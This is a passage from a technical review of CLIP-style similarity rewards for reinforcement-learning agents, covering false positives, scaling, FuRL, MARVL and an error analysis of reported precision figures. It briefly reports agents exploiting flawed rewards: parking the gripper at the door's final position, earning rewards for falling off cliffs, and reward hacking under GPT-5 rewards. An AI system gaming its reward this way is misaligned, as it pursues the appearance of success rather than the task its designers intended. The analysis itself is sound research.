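These agents were probably receiving false positives almost constantly if Huang and colleagues' definition is taken literally. They learned anyway because of how the task is built. Every episode lasts 100 steps, so a constant extra reward per step raises every policy's total equally. The correct pose only has to score higher than other poses. And because the task is to hold a pose, the designer wants the agent to collect the reward repeatedly in one place.

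The researchers also controlled for episode length in their simpler tests. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the episode normally ends when the pole falls. Under that rule, any positive reward would teach the agent to balance the pole, however bad the reward model, so they removed the early ending.

They tested model size on kneeling alone, with two runs per model. Three CLIP models (RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14) had a success rate of 0%. The largest one publicly available, ViT-bigG-14, had 100%. The reward itself improved much more smoothly. They measured it with the EPIC distance, which for these tasks is

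$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and a human's label of "kneeling" or "not kneeling". A perfect match gives 0, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5, and no relation gives about 0.71. The distance shrank steadily with model size, with no warning of the jump from 0% to 100%.

The result is striking, but the experiment was small. RN50 comes from a different model family with different training data, so the models differed in more than size. The images used to compute the EPIC distance all came from an agent trained with the largest model, so they may leave out any odd poses found by agents trained with the smaller models.

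### Ending the episode makes a false positive final

Neither paper had to deal with an agent that earns its reward in the wrong place and stays there. Baumli and colleagues avoided this by ending the episode, which limits an agent's total reward to 1, so the endless false reward worth 10 in the earlier example can't occur.

The drawback is that a false positive now ends the attempt. Suppose a misleading view is 10 steps away and the real goal is 100 steps away, with a discount factor of 0.99. The false reward is worth 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90, and the real one about 0.37. The agent can't collect both, so its best policy is to go to the misleading view every time. If the false reward were a one-off 0.1 and the episode continued, it would only delay the agent.

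Random errors add up too. If one frame in 200 triggers the reward by mistake, independently of the others, an agent that needs 200 steps to reach its goal has a 63% chance that a false reward ends the episode first. Real errors cluster around particular views, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. A missed success does far less harm here, because if the model fails to recognise the mug in the agent's hand, the episode continues and the next frame may trigger the reward.

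This design tolerates false negatives but depends on false positives being rare, which fits Huang and colleagues' view despite the paper's optimism. The agents' success suggests that false positives were rare enough in Playhouse and AndroidEnv. The design is also hard to extend to a walkthrough, because the game can't end after the first of 97 sentences. The nearest equivalent is to move the instruction pointer after a single reward, but a false positive would then make the agent skip a sentence permanently, just as it would end the game early in the original design.

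### Were the tasks too easy?

Huang and colleagues reply that CLIP rewards have succeeded mostly on short tasks, citing Rocamonde and colleagues' CartPole, MountainCar and humanoid experiments as examples. They have a point, since each humanoid task involves a single pose, described in one sentence, and lasts 100 steps. The Playhouse tasks are harder, particularly picking up one object and taking it to another, but a single final view can still show whether the agent succeeded.

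But the reply doesn't establish that length makes the difference. MountainCar, in which a car has to get up a hill, is short and simple, and CLIP still failed on it with the standard graphics. After Rocamonde and colleagues added realistic textures, their agents succeeded every time at most values of α. On the kneeling task, realistic textures raised the success rate from 36% to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. Huang and colleagues' three games are long, but they also look nothing like photographs. Their walkthroughs consist mostly of commands such as "climb down the middle ladder", the kind of wording that did worse in AndroidEnv, although further training on matched pairs may have made up for this.

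Huang and colleagues' comparison of CLIP with X-CLIP also doesn't show that a larger model would have failed in the same way, because the two models differ in kind and not just in size. Separating the effects of encoder size and visual realism would require running the same long task with several sizes of encoder, each with both abstract and realistic graphics.

Their Crafter results count against relying on a model's accuracy alone. The CLIP model they trained further reached a precision of about 0.98 on test recordings, yet agents trained with its rewards scored below plain PPO. They attribute this to situations outside the training data, though the poor Crafter instructions may be partly responsible.

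### Larger and newer encoders since 2023

Later tests of dual encoders give the scaling claim less support. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) used similarity rewards to train a language model to write programs that draw pictures. CLIP ViT-L/14 was only marginally better than the much smaller ViT-B/32. Switching to SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, helped more than using a larger encoder from the same family, and SigLIP's Large version did slightly worse than its Base version on questions about what the pictures showed.

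*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) made a similar comparison on a simulated racing track, where the reward included a bonus based on CLIP's similarity to descriptions of good driving. The average collision cost was 22.5 with ViT-B/32 (151 million parameters) and 26.9 with ViT-L/14 (428 million), a difference well within the variation between runs. The larger encoder showed no sign of helping, but this is a weak test because none of the cars completed even one stage of the track and the collision cost largely depended on how far they drove.

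A model with more parameters isn't always better. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char (2026) trained CLIP models with different combinations of image and text encoders. For most image encoders, enlarging the text encoder beyond a certain size caused overfitting and made the model worse at tasks it hadn't trained on. Adjusting the regularization separately for images and text fixed this, so the problem comes from training rather than a hard limit. Training matters for specialised reward models too. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) compared training objectives on equal terms and found that simpler ranking-based ones did better, which suggests that much of the apparent progress in recent methods came from data and architecture.

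Many researchers don't use the largest encoders. *MVR* (2026) ran Rocamonde and colleagues' method with ViT-H-14, to match the size of its own video model, and *VLM-AR3L* (2026) used ViT-L/14 for its CLIP baseline. Encoders of both sizes had scored 0% on kneeling in 2023, so a poor result for CLIP in such comparisons is weak evidence of what the largest model could do. Small encoders can still be good enough for some purposes. *Reward-Zero* (2026) found that ViT-B/32 recognised forward progress in a task better than models that first write a caption, and about 400 times faster. The encoder's signal was noisier when the relevant objects were small or partly hidden.

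Most of the newer evidence for scaling comes from generative models, which produce text and so work differently from dual encoders. In *PromptEcho* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model gave better rewards for training an image generator than an 8-billion-parameter one, and *RewardDance* (2025) reports steady gains from 1 to 26 billion parameters. In *SoliReward* (2025), however, video reward models improved a great deal between 1 and 8 billion parameters but little between 8 and 14 billion, and at 14 billion they separated good videos from bad ones less clearly on unfamiliar material.

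For dual encoders that reward agents, the scaling claim still rests mainly on the two papers from 2023. The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 found little benefit from size, but they stopped at ViT-L/14 and SigLIP Large, which are much smaller than the model that produced successful kneeling. A jump at larger sizes remains possible, but the evidence for one in agent training comes from a single pose and two runs.

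## The view that poor guidance along the whole path is the main fault

A reward model can mislead an agent without making a single glaring error. If the score fluctuates, stays flat or drops as the agent nears the goal, an agent that follows it may never finish the task. Two groups working with simulated robot arms treat this as a central problem with similarity rewards. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) corrects the score while the agent is learning. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits each task into stages and rebuilds the score for each stage.

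### Fuzzy rewards

Fu and colleagues call a similarity reward fuzzy when it captures the rough meaning of a task but gets details wrong. When they plotted the score along an expert's run of a button-pressing task, it followed the expert's progress only loosely. They accept that a larger model may be less fuzzy, but they don't expect the problem to go away if the model isn't trained on the task.

The same fault showed up in what agents learned. One agent, told to close a window, moved its gripper near the window but never touched the handle. Another, told to open a door, moved its gripper to where the gripper would be after opening the door and got stuck there with the door shut. This agent never succeeded during training.

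The second agent was collecting false positives, as Huang and colleagues define them. Fu and colleagues found others when they scored a half-trained agent that could move the arm but never finished the task. Some of its states scored at least as high as the expert's success. The two views therefore describe many of the same events but differ over the remedy. Fu and colleagues try to put the scores in the right order, while Huang and colleagues try to withhold the wrong ones.

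### Reward alignment

Fu and colleagues assume that the environment reports success, and they add the similarity reward at a small weight:

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}+0.05\,r_t^{\text{VLM}}$$

Their VLM is LIV, a dual encoder built for robot tasks. They leave it unchanged and attach a small two-layer network to each encoder's output, and the similarity reward is the cosine between the outputs of these two networks. Reward alignment means training the small networks so that better views score higher than worse ones. The loss for one pair of views is

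$$\ell(\text{better},\text{worse})=\max\big(0,\;r^{\text{VLM}}(\text{worse})-r^{\text{VLM}}(\text{better})+\delta\big)$$

with a margin δ of 0.1. If the better view scores 0.30 and the worse one 0.28, the loss is 0.08. It reaches zero once the better view leads by 0.1.

Which view counts as better depends on whether the agent has succeeded yet. Before the first success, the program compares views with a picture of the finished task and prefers the closer one. After that, it adds up two losses:

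$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(o^{p},o^{n})\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(o^{p}_{i},o^{p}_{i-10})\big]$$

Here *o*ᵖ is a view from a successful run and *o*ⁿ is a view from a failed one. The first term trains the networks to score successful runs above failed ones, which should reduce false positives. The second trains them to score each view in a successful run above the view ten steps earlier, which makes the reward track progress.

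The first term is crude because a failed run may contain a good approach to the handle, and the opening frames of successful and failed runs look much the same. The loss also fixes only the order of the scores, not their level, so the aligned score stays below 1 even at the goal, but Fu and colleagues think the right order is enough.

### Relay training

Most of the alignment step needs at least one success, and an agent stuck in a corner never succeeds. Fu and colleagues therefore add a second agent that learns from the task reward alone. At the start of each episode, the program picks a turn length of 50, 100, 150 or 200 steps, and the two agents alternate until the episode ends. Both use soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that can learn from stored experience collected by either agent, so they share one store. Once the store holds 2,500 samples from successful runs, the second agent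 stops acting.

The relative sizes of the rewards may explain why this helps. Fu and colleagues subtract 1 from the task reward, so the agent gets −1 per step before success and 0 on success. Even a change in cosine from −1 to 1 would change the similarity reward by only 0.1 per step. Unless the goal is very far away, finishing the task is therefore worth much more than staying at any spot with a falsely high score. The agent in the corner had never found the best policy for its reward, much like the agent that keeps choosing the dead-end corridor in the earlier example.

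Huang and colleagues don't dispute this remedy. They describe exploration policies of this kind as complementary to their own reward.

### Results on ten Meta-World tasks

Fu and colleagues tested FuRL on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with a fixed goal position in each run. They trained each agent for a million steps and repeated the training with five random seeds. The agents received positions from the simulator, and only the reward model used the camera. The table gives success rates as percentages, and the average covers all ten tasks.

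| Agent | Similarity reward | Relay | Button press | Door open | Push | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | No | 0 | 50 | 0 | 37 |
| LIV | Raw | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Relay | Raw | Yes | 0→60 | 80 | 0 | 54 |
| FuRL without goal picture | Aligned after first success | Yes | 80 | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| FuRL | Aligned throughout | Yes | 100 | 100 | 80 | 76 |

The arrow marks the change from the LIV agent, which had the same raw reward on the same task but no relay. The 50% for SAC on door opening must be an error, because each seed scores either 0 or 100, so the average over five seeds can only be a multiple of 20. The error changes SAC's overall average by at most one point.

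The agent scored nine points lower with the raw LIV reward than with no similarity reward, which fits the first view. With CLIP in place of LIV, the raw reward made almost no difference on average (38%), and the full method reached 70%. Agents trained with only a similarity reward failed every task, with or without goal-baseline regularization.

Relay training gave the largest gain, 26 points, without correcting the score. Alignment after the first success added 16 points, and the goal picture added another 6. So escaping bad spots helped at least as much here as having a better score. But Fu and colleagues didn't test a relay between two agents that both lacked the similarity reward, so some of the 26 points may come simply from having two agents explore.

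Further ablations show that alignment can't replace relay training. Agents trained without relay failed completely at button pressing and door opening, while those trained without alignment did consistently worse than the full method. A version without the pretrained model's representations did worse than FuRL but still beat plain SAC, so part of the benefit comes from learning a reward from the agent's own successes rather than from the VLM.

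The advantage shrank when the goal moved between episodes. Average success was 49.8% for SAC, 57.4% for relay alone and 64.6% for FuRL. In both settings, every method scored zero on inserting a peg and on picking up and placing an object. Fu and colleagues attribute these failures to the need to master several subtasks in a row, where a single score for the whole task gives the least guidance.

### Three faults and a view-independent encoder

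Zhou and colleagues blame similarity rewards' poor guidance on three faults:

- **Camera views.** They compared images of five Meta-World tasks from three camera positions. CLIP's vectors formed groups by camera position and not by task, so a change of angle could move the score more than a change in what the robot had done.
- **Progress.** Along an expert's run, the score oscillated and sometimes fell as the robot approached the goal.
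- **Meaning.** When they scored images from five tasks against all five instructions, the correct pairs barely stood out from the mismatches.

Other papers also report poor guidance along the path. *SRPO* (2025) reports fluctuating progress curves from ImageBind, another general-purpose embedding model. For some tasks, no single image can show progress. According to *MVR*, an image-based reward for running leads a humanoid to keep repeating the pose that looks most like running instead of learning to alternate its legs.

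To fix the first fault, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on 500 images. They used two copies of the image encoder, one for the scene and one for the camera position, plus a decoder that rebuilds images. To rebuild scene A as seen from camera 2, the decoder receives the scene vector from a picture of A taken by another camera, and the camera vector from a picture of another scene taken by camera 2. It can do this well only if the scene vector leaves out the camera position. After training, they kept only the scene encoder. When they switched cameras every five steps during an expert's run, the original score jumped around, while the new one stayed fairly steady.

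### Projection onto a task direction

To address the second fault, Zhou and colleagues split each task into stages, each with its own short instruction and target image. The program moves to the next stage when the current view is almost identical to the target image, with a similarity above 0.997. Huang and colleagues' loop instead moves to the next instruction once the agent has collected enough reward, whether or not the agent has finished the current one.

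Within a stage, they keep the part of each vector that points from the start towards the target and shrink the rest. For a direction **d**, the projection is

$$P_{\mathbf d}(\mathbf x)=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf x+\alpha\,\frac{\mathbf d\cdot\mathbf x}{\mathbf d\cdot\mathbf d}\,\mathbf d$$

where the fraction times **d** is the part of **x** that lies along **d**, and α is 0.8. For images, **d** is the target image's vector minus the starting image's vector, and the program applies the projection to the change since the start:

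$$\mathbf e'_{t}=P_{\mathbf d}(\mathbf e_t-\mathbf e_{\text{start}})+\mathbf e_{\text{start}}$$

For text, **d** runs from a neutral phrase, "robot arm", to the stage's instruction, much as in goal-baseline regularization. The reward is the cosine similarity between the projected image and the projected text.

In this invented example, the start is (1, 0, 0), and the target and the projected instruction are both (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third entry represents irrelevant background.

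| Point in the run | Image vector | Raw cosine | Cosine after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | (0.8, 0.4, 0) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Three-quarters done | (0.7, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The robot has made progress, but the raw score falls because the background has changed. The projection reduces the background entry from 0.6 to 0.12, and the score rises as it should.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the projection shrinks everything at right angles to **d** by a factor of 1 − α. Their claim that the reward then rises with progress depends on the assumption that movement along **d** increases with progress on average. Their plots support this assumption for expert runs, but a learning agent may behave differently. If it puts its gripper in the final position while the door stays shut, the image may still move some way along **d**, and the projection would preserve that false progress.

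### A soft threshold against small false rewards

The last component deals with false positives directly. Zhou and colleagues observe that irrelevant actions often earn small positive scores, which an agent can pile up without making progress. They record the scores from the first 10,000 steps, when the agent acts at random, and set a threshold θ at the 97th percentile. The reward is then

$$r_t^{\text{VLM}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-100(\tilde r_t-\theta)}}$$

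where *r̃*ₜ is the projected similarity. A score 0.05 below θ earns about 0.007, a score at θ earns 0.5, and a score 0.05 above it earns about 0.993. As in FuRL, the program multiplies this by 0.05 before adding it to the task reward.

Zhou and colleagues' work partly supports the first view. Their method was meant to make the score follow progress, but it still needed a filter for false rewards, and their reason for the filter is close to Huang and colleagues' explanation.

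The threshold θ is set so that about 300 of the 10,000 random steps score above it, and most of these are probably not real progress. The formula doesn't prevent an agent from learning to return to those views. The curve also flattens quickly at the top, so raising the score from 0.05 to 0.10 above θ adds less than 0.01 to the reward. The threshold therefore removes some of the progress signal that the projection was meant to recover, although the agent gets a new target when it moves to a new stage.

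### What removing each part did

Zhou and colleagues tested MARVL on eight Meta-World tasks with five seeds each. They report that it learned faster and succeeded more often than the other VLM rewards on all eight. It matched an agent trained on Meta-World's hand-written dense reward on button pressing and window closing, and beat it on pushing and door opening. They show these results as curves and give no table of final scores.

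The comparison with FuRL may not be quite fair. Zhou and colleagues say they kept the original settings, but they list a ranking margin of 0.25 for FuRL, where Fu and colleagues used 0.1. They also say that BiMI, Huang and colleagues' stricter reward, has not solved the false positive problem. Their experiments don't test that claim, because BiMI isn't among the baselines (SAC, LIV, FuRL and relay alone).

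The ablations don't show that poor guidance along the path is the most important fault. Removing the scene encoder consistently lowered performance. Removing either the projection or the stages made agents learn much more slowly but left their final success unchanged, although in a separate test on drawer opening, removing the projection lowered final success too. Removing the soft threshold, the part aimed at false positives, slowed learning on door opening and caused the most dramatic result of the set, a collapse in performance on button pressing.

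### Why a stricter cutoff cannot repair a falling score

The two views part most clearly over what happens near the goal. Suppose that an agent opening a drawer gets these scores:

| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Gripper approaches | 0.24 |
| Gripper holds the handle | 0.29 |
| Drawer half open | 0.27 |
| Drawer open | 0.26 |

A cutoff of 0.28 produces a false positive by rewarding the agent for holding the handle, and a false negative by not rewarding it for opening the drawer. Raising the cutoff to 0.30 removes the false positive, but then the agent gets no reward. Lowering it to 0.25 rewards the open drawer, along with the two unfinished stages. No cutoff can reward the open drawer without also rewarding the held handle, because the held handle scores higher and a cutoff can't change the order of the scores. To fix that, the designer has to change the score itself, as alignment and projection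 try to do.

A flat score causes a similar problem. In *RMTL*, Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a cube and found that the score for a single instruction barely changed over much of the run. The agent trained on that reward never succeeded, even though the encoder was large and recent. Success reached about 98% with separate instructions for approaching, aligning and grasping, and a trained controller to choose between them. The controller first learned from a rule based on the measured distance between gripper and cube, so some of the information about progress came from the simulator, not the VLM. The score for the last instruction also went flat once the gripper held the cube, and Ateş and colleagues added a one-off bonus for completing the task.

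Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, separate the two kinds of failure more directly. Their reward model takes video as input, reasons in text and estimates progress, so it isn't a dual encoder. When agents trained with its rewards failed to learn a task, the rewards were usually too flat or noisy to learn from, whereas agents trained with GPT-5's rewards mostly failed through reward hacking. Removing the written reasoning made the reward flatter, and training the model only on near-expert videos made reward hacking more common. A designer can therefore reduce one kind of failure and still be left with the other. Still, the model that erred towards weak rewards was much more useful than GPT-5. Agents trained with its rewards reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5.

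A reward for progress can still produce false positives. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle of several drawers, using a learned reward model called Robometer. One version rewarded the robot at each step according to Robometer's estimate of progress and ended the episode when Robometer classified the task as complete. Success rose by 5.7 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer instead of the right one rose by 11.1 points. With the simulator's true measure of completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. Pulling open the wrong drawer looks like steady progress, so a reward can rise smoothly along the whole path and still lead the robot to the wrong drawer.

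## How often similarity rewards are wrong, and where the errors fall

In *Overcoming Reward Model Noise in Instruction-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) argued that false positives are more common and more harmful than false negatives. These claims are separate, because if false positives outnumber false negatives 1,000 to one, they may well do more damage in total even if each one does very little. To find out how common the errors are, Huang and colleagues altered correct pairs of behaviour and instruction, mapped where agents collected rewards, and compared the timing of rewards and successes.

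### State entanglement and composition insensitivity

Huang and colleagues trace false positives to two failures of cosine similarity. One is state entanglement, where the score responds to shared words and objects but not to what the behaviour changes in the world. In their example, "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share a verb and an object, so their vectors may be close even though the outcomes are very different. An agent that takes the blue pill could then earn most of the reward for taking the red one.

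Composition insensitivity means the score doesn't drop enough when the behaviour is incomplete or in the wrong order. An agent told to "pick up a tool, then fix a machine" might score highly for picking up the tool even if it never touches the machine. An agent told to "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance" might score just as highly for doing the maintenance while the machinery is still running.

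### Scores for altered pairs

To test for both failures, Huang and colleagues took clips of expert play with matching instructions and altered either the clip or the text. They compared the scores of these altered pairs with those of unaltered pairs and of pairs whose instruction had nothing to do with the clip. The examples below use commands like those in the *Montezuma's Revenge* walkthrough.

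| Alteration | Clip | Text | What it tests | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the clip | Climbing down, played backwards | "Climb down the ladder" | Direction of change | Low |
| Negate the text | Climbing down | "Do not climb down the ladder" | Meaning of the whole sentence | Low |
| Join two pairs, swap one order | Rope, then ladder | Ladder, then rope | Order of steps | Low |
| Join two pairs, cut the clip | Ladder only | Ladder, then rope | Completion | Low |
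| Join two pairs, cut the text | Ladder, then rope | Ladder only | Partial mismatch | Debatable |
| Reword the text | Climbing down | "Go down the ladder" | Tolerance of new wording | High |

Reversal and negation test for state entanglement, while swaps and cuts test for composition insensitivity. The models could tell matches from plain mismatches but gave high scores to altered pairs in all three games. Negation produced the worst results. Huang and colleagues point out that language models in general handle negation badly.

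The scores appear as plots, without an error rate for each alteration. The tests therefore show that the weaknesses exist, but not how often they affect an agent in training. Some of the alterations also have little to do with the training loop. The sample walkthrough commands are all positive, so a model that ignores "do not" would rarely cause errors there. The program scores one instruction at a time, so the model never has to judge the order of two instructions. When the text describes only part of the clip, a high score may be correct, because an agent that climbs the ladder and then grabs the rope has still climbed the ladder.

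Reversed and shortened clips are the most relevant, since an agent early in training often goes the wrong way or stops halfway. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, following the walkthrough means climbing down some ladders and up others. A model that scores both directions the same will reward an agent for going back the way it came.

According to the earlier version of the paper, the researchers had used similar altered pairs as hard negatives (deliberately difficult mismatches) when they trained the models further. The later version's description of the training omits this. If they did use them, the result is more worrying, because the weakness remained after training that directly targeted it.

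### Descriptions with one false detail

In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) measured a closely related weakness. They took a short, true description of a photograph, such as "a dog", and added one plausible but false detail to make what they call a half-truth, such as "a dog on a skateboard". A good model should score the true description higher.

On 509 such comparisons from COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs, CLIP preferred the true description only 34.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better when the false detail was an object (40.2%) than when it was a relation between objects (27.8%). In repeat tests, CLIP scored 28.6% with false details from a different language model and 36.1% with photographs from another collection. The researchers checked all 1,437 comparisons by hand.

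Kargi and colleagues blame CLIP's training, which matches each image to a whole caption. The other captions in the batch mostly describe quite different scenes, so CLIP can pick the right one by the objects it names and gets little training in checking how those objects relate to one another. A preference for longer, more detailed text could also explain part of the result.

The 66% failure rate is not a false positive rate for an agent, because the half-truth test changes the text while keeping the image fixed, whereas a reward model compares changing images with a fixed instruction. But many game instructions depend on relations between objects, the kind of detail that CLIP handled worst. For example, an agent told to jump over a skull might stand next to it instead, which matches the object in the instruction but not the relation.

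Kargi and colleagues made CLIP much more accurate by fine-tuning it to prefer short true phrases to slightly edited false ones, such as "horse near barn" to "horse inside barn". With the same small encoder, ViT-B/32, accuracy rose from 34.0% to 76.4%, and accuracy on relations rose from 27.8% to 79.2%. The false phrases have to include the kind of error being tested. Accuracy on relations was 36.5% when the researchers added only false objects to full captions, and 82.7% when they also added false relations.

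With the same fine-tuning, the larger ViT-L/14 encoder raised overall accuracy to 80.4%, but only because accuracy on objects rose from 73.6% to 86.6%. Accuracy on relations fell from 79.2% to 74.1%, so larger models may not solve the problem. Fine-tuning also made the small encoder worse at classifying images it hadn't trained on, with average accuracy falling from 63.6% to 59.9%.

### Objects that look or sound alike

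Similarity can also go wrong because it measures the wrong kind of likeness. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to pack a bag for an art class by watching someone pack a paintbrush. At the next class, when there's no paintbrush on the table, an image-based measure picks a dish scrubber because it looks like a paintbrush, and a language-based measure picks a toothbrush because its name is similar. Both miss the modelling clay, which is what the person would want.

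The scrubber and the toothbrush are false positives, and the clay is a false negative. All three come from the same fault, so a designer can't assume that a reward model with many false positives will have few false negatives.

Amin and colleagues trained a reward function on one set of objects, then matched each new object to a familiar one or labeled it irrelevant. They gave the language model GPT-4o pairs of demonstrations, one preferred by a person and one not, and asked it to infer the person's goal. A second prompt asked it to turn that goal into a question that groups objects by purpose, and a third asked it to match the new objects by that purpose.

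They compared this method with image similarity from the DINO model and text similarity from the BERT model. They measured how often each method's reward identified the preferred of two trajectories, across four simulated tasks and more than 50 unfamiliar objects. The new method beat the next best by about 20% on packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, and by about 7% on placing a mug and sweeping up a spill.

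The researchers also tested the simpler measures in their best case, using the correct answers to choose the cutoff. Even then, image and text similarity had high error rates on deliberately confusing objects. A cutoff that handled one kind of lookalike would fail on another. The same problem occurs in the drawer example, where the toothbrush scores higher than the clay and no cutoff can reverse their order.

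The evidence is indirect, since neither DINO nor BERT compares images with text as CLIP does. Amin and colleagues also supplied descriptions of the objects, so the language model didn't have to recognise them through a camera. When they gave it the objects without the inferred purpose, it missed many relevant ones, which suggests that identifying an object isn't enough to determine whether it counts as success.

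### Rewards for falling off a cliff

Tests on altered pairs and photographs show what a model gets wrong on chosen examples, but they don't show where a learning agent will go. Huang and colleagues therefore made heat maps of where agents collected rewards during training. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to grab the key and leave the room. It collected rewards across large parts of the room, not just at the places named in the walkthrough, and some of these rewards were for falling off cliffs.

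The researchers don't explain why falling earned a reward. A figure falling past a ledge may look much like one climbing down a ladder, especially in a single frame that is mostly unchanged background.

The spread of the rewards is weaker evidence than the falls, because the raw cosine is above zero almost everywhere. A heat map of total reward also combines the size of each reward with the number of visits. A spot the agent visits 1,000 times for a reward of 0.01 each time has the same total as a spot it visits five times for 2.0 each time. Dividing each total by the number of visits would give the average reward per visit.

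### Rewards before and after the goal

In Crafter and Minigrid, the camera view moves, so a fixed map of the screen isn't much use. Huang and colleagues instead measured the step offset, the number of steps from a reward to the moment the agent reaches the instruction's goal. If the agent touches the right object at step 40, a reward at step 33 has an offset of +7 and counts as a false positive, because the agent hasn't finished. A reward at step 45 has an offset of −5 and counts as a false negative, because the model missed the success when it happened.

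The paper found both false positives and false negatives. Minigrid had many negative offsets, which the paper attributes to the environment's abstract shapes looking nothing like CLIP's training images. Similarity rewards also lowered scores most in Minigrid, which counts against the claim that false positives are the main problem.

The sign of the offset is a crude test, and the size of the offset matters at least as much. A reward that comes one step early counts as a false positive, but it may do no harm if the agent is already facing the object and about to touch it. A reward that comes one step late is slightly delayed rather than missed entirely.

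The measure also leaves out many of the worst cases. If the agent never reaches the goal in an episode, there is no moment of success to measure from, so the rewards in that episode have no offset even though all of them are false. Such episodes are common early in training, so the offsets probably understate the number of false positives in that period.

### High precision on test recordings

These problems are surprising because the same models did well on recordings they hadn't trained on. For this test, Huang and colleagues turned the scores into yes-or-no answers using a cutoff they had chosen from correct pairs. The last column of the table shows F1, a standard summary of precision and recall, calculated from the two columns before it.

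| Game | Encoder and reward model | F1 as printed | Precision | Recall | F1 recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | CLIP, ELLM- | 0.854 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.977 |
| Crafter | CLIP, Pixl2R | 0.762 | 0.980 | 0.984 | 0.982 |
| Crafter | X-CLIP, ELLM- | 0.287 | 0.210 | 0.966 | 0.344 |
| Minigrid | CLIP, ELLM- | 0.785 | 0.726 | 0.976 | 0.833 |
| Minigrid | CLIP, Pixl2R | 0.759 | 0.699 | 0.962 | 0.810 |
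| Minigrid | X-CLIP, ELLM- | 0.264 | 0.172 | 0.970 | 0.292 |
| Montezuma | CLIP, ELLM- | 0.883 | 0.884 | 0.948 | 0.915 |
| Montezuma | CLIP, Pixl2R | 0.765 | 0.834 | 0.984 | 0.903 |
| Montezuma | X-CLIP, ELLM- | 0.805 | 0.804 | 0.966 | 0.878 |

None of the printed F1 scores follows from the printed precision and recall. The formula is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

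and the result always lies between the two. For Pixl2R in Crafter, precision and recall are both about 0.98, so F1 should be too, but the paper gives 0.762.

The accuracy figures for the two CLIP models in Crafter are also inconsistent with their precision and recall. With Pixl2R's precision and recall, at most 3.6% of its answers could be wrong, even if every test pair were a true match, but its printed accuracy of 90.3% means that 9.7% were wrong. At least one number in each of these rows must be wrong, so the 0.98 may be unreliable.

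Elsewhere the numbers are more consistent. In four of the other seven rows, precision, recall and accuracy together imply that about 20% of the test pairs were true matches. A model that accepted every pair would therefore have a precision of about 0.20. X-CLIP's precision in Crafter was 0.21, so it had learned almost nothing useful about which pairs matched. Huang and colleagues suspect that the cartoonish graphics caused this. According to the earlier version of the paper, they used CLIP for the later experiments, so X-CLIP's failure doesn't explain why the agents did badly.

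The researchers' explanation is that the agents met situations unlike those in the recordings. The training clips came from experts, who rarely fall off cliffs or stand about next to ladders, as beginners do. The test measured how well a model could tell one piece of competent play from another, which is easier than telling success from a clumsy attempt at the same thing.

Recall can also be worse during training than on recorded data. The CLIP models missed only 2% to 4% of true matches on the Minigrid recordings, but the step offsets showed that they missed many successes during training.

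The test may also have measured a different reward from the one the agents received. The cutoff in the table is part of BiMI, and the agents that scored below plain PPO trained without that cutoff, so the precision of 0.98 does not apply to their reward.

### Rare successes make false positives common

As the earlier example of 1,000 clips showed, precision falls when successes are rare. For a beginner, the effect can be extreme. Suppose the agent visits 10,000 states and fulfils the instruction in 10 of them, and the model is wrong 1% of the time in each direction. It wrongly rewards 1% of the 9,990 failures, which is about 100. It misses 1% of the 10 successes, which is 0.1 on average, and rewards the other 9.9. Precision is then

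$$\frac{9.9}{9.9+99.9}\approx 9\%$$

The model is right 99% of the time, but 10 out of every 11 rewards are false. There are also about 1,000 false positives for every false negative, which is just the ratio of failures to successes. As the agent improves, the imbalance disappears:

| Successes in 10,000 states | False positives | False negatives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 9% |
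| 100 | 99 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 92% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 50 | 99% |

The trouble is that the agent has to learn from the first row to get to the last.

This calculation supports the claim that false positives are more common, but it also makes the claim less interesting, because any detector of rare events has this problem, whether or not it uses cosine similarity. In the first row, a model that missed half the successes would still produce only 5 false negatives, against about 100 false positives. Even if it missed every success, false negatives would outnumber false positives only if it wrongly rewarded fewer than one failure in 1,000.

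By the same arithmetic, precision on the test pairs overstates precision early in training. About 20% of the test pairs were true matches, a far higher share than an agent would produce when it starts learning. In Minigrid, a precision of 0.726 at that rate means that the CLIP version of ELLM- accepted about 9% of mismatches. If an agent succeeds in one state out of 1,000 and the model's error rates stay the same, precision falls to about 1%. In Crafter, if we trust the precision of 0.985 and assume the same 20% share of true matches, ELLM- accepted only about 0.4% of mismatches, but its precision would still fall to about 20% at one success per 1,000 states.

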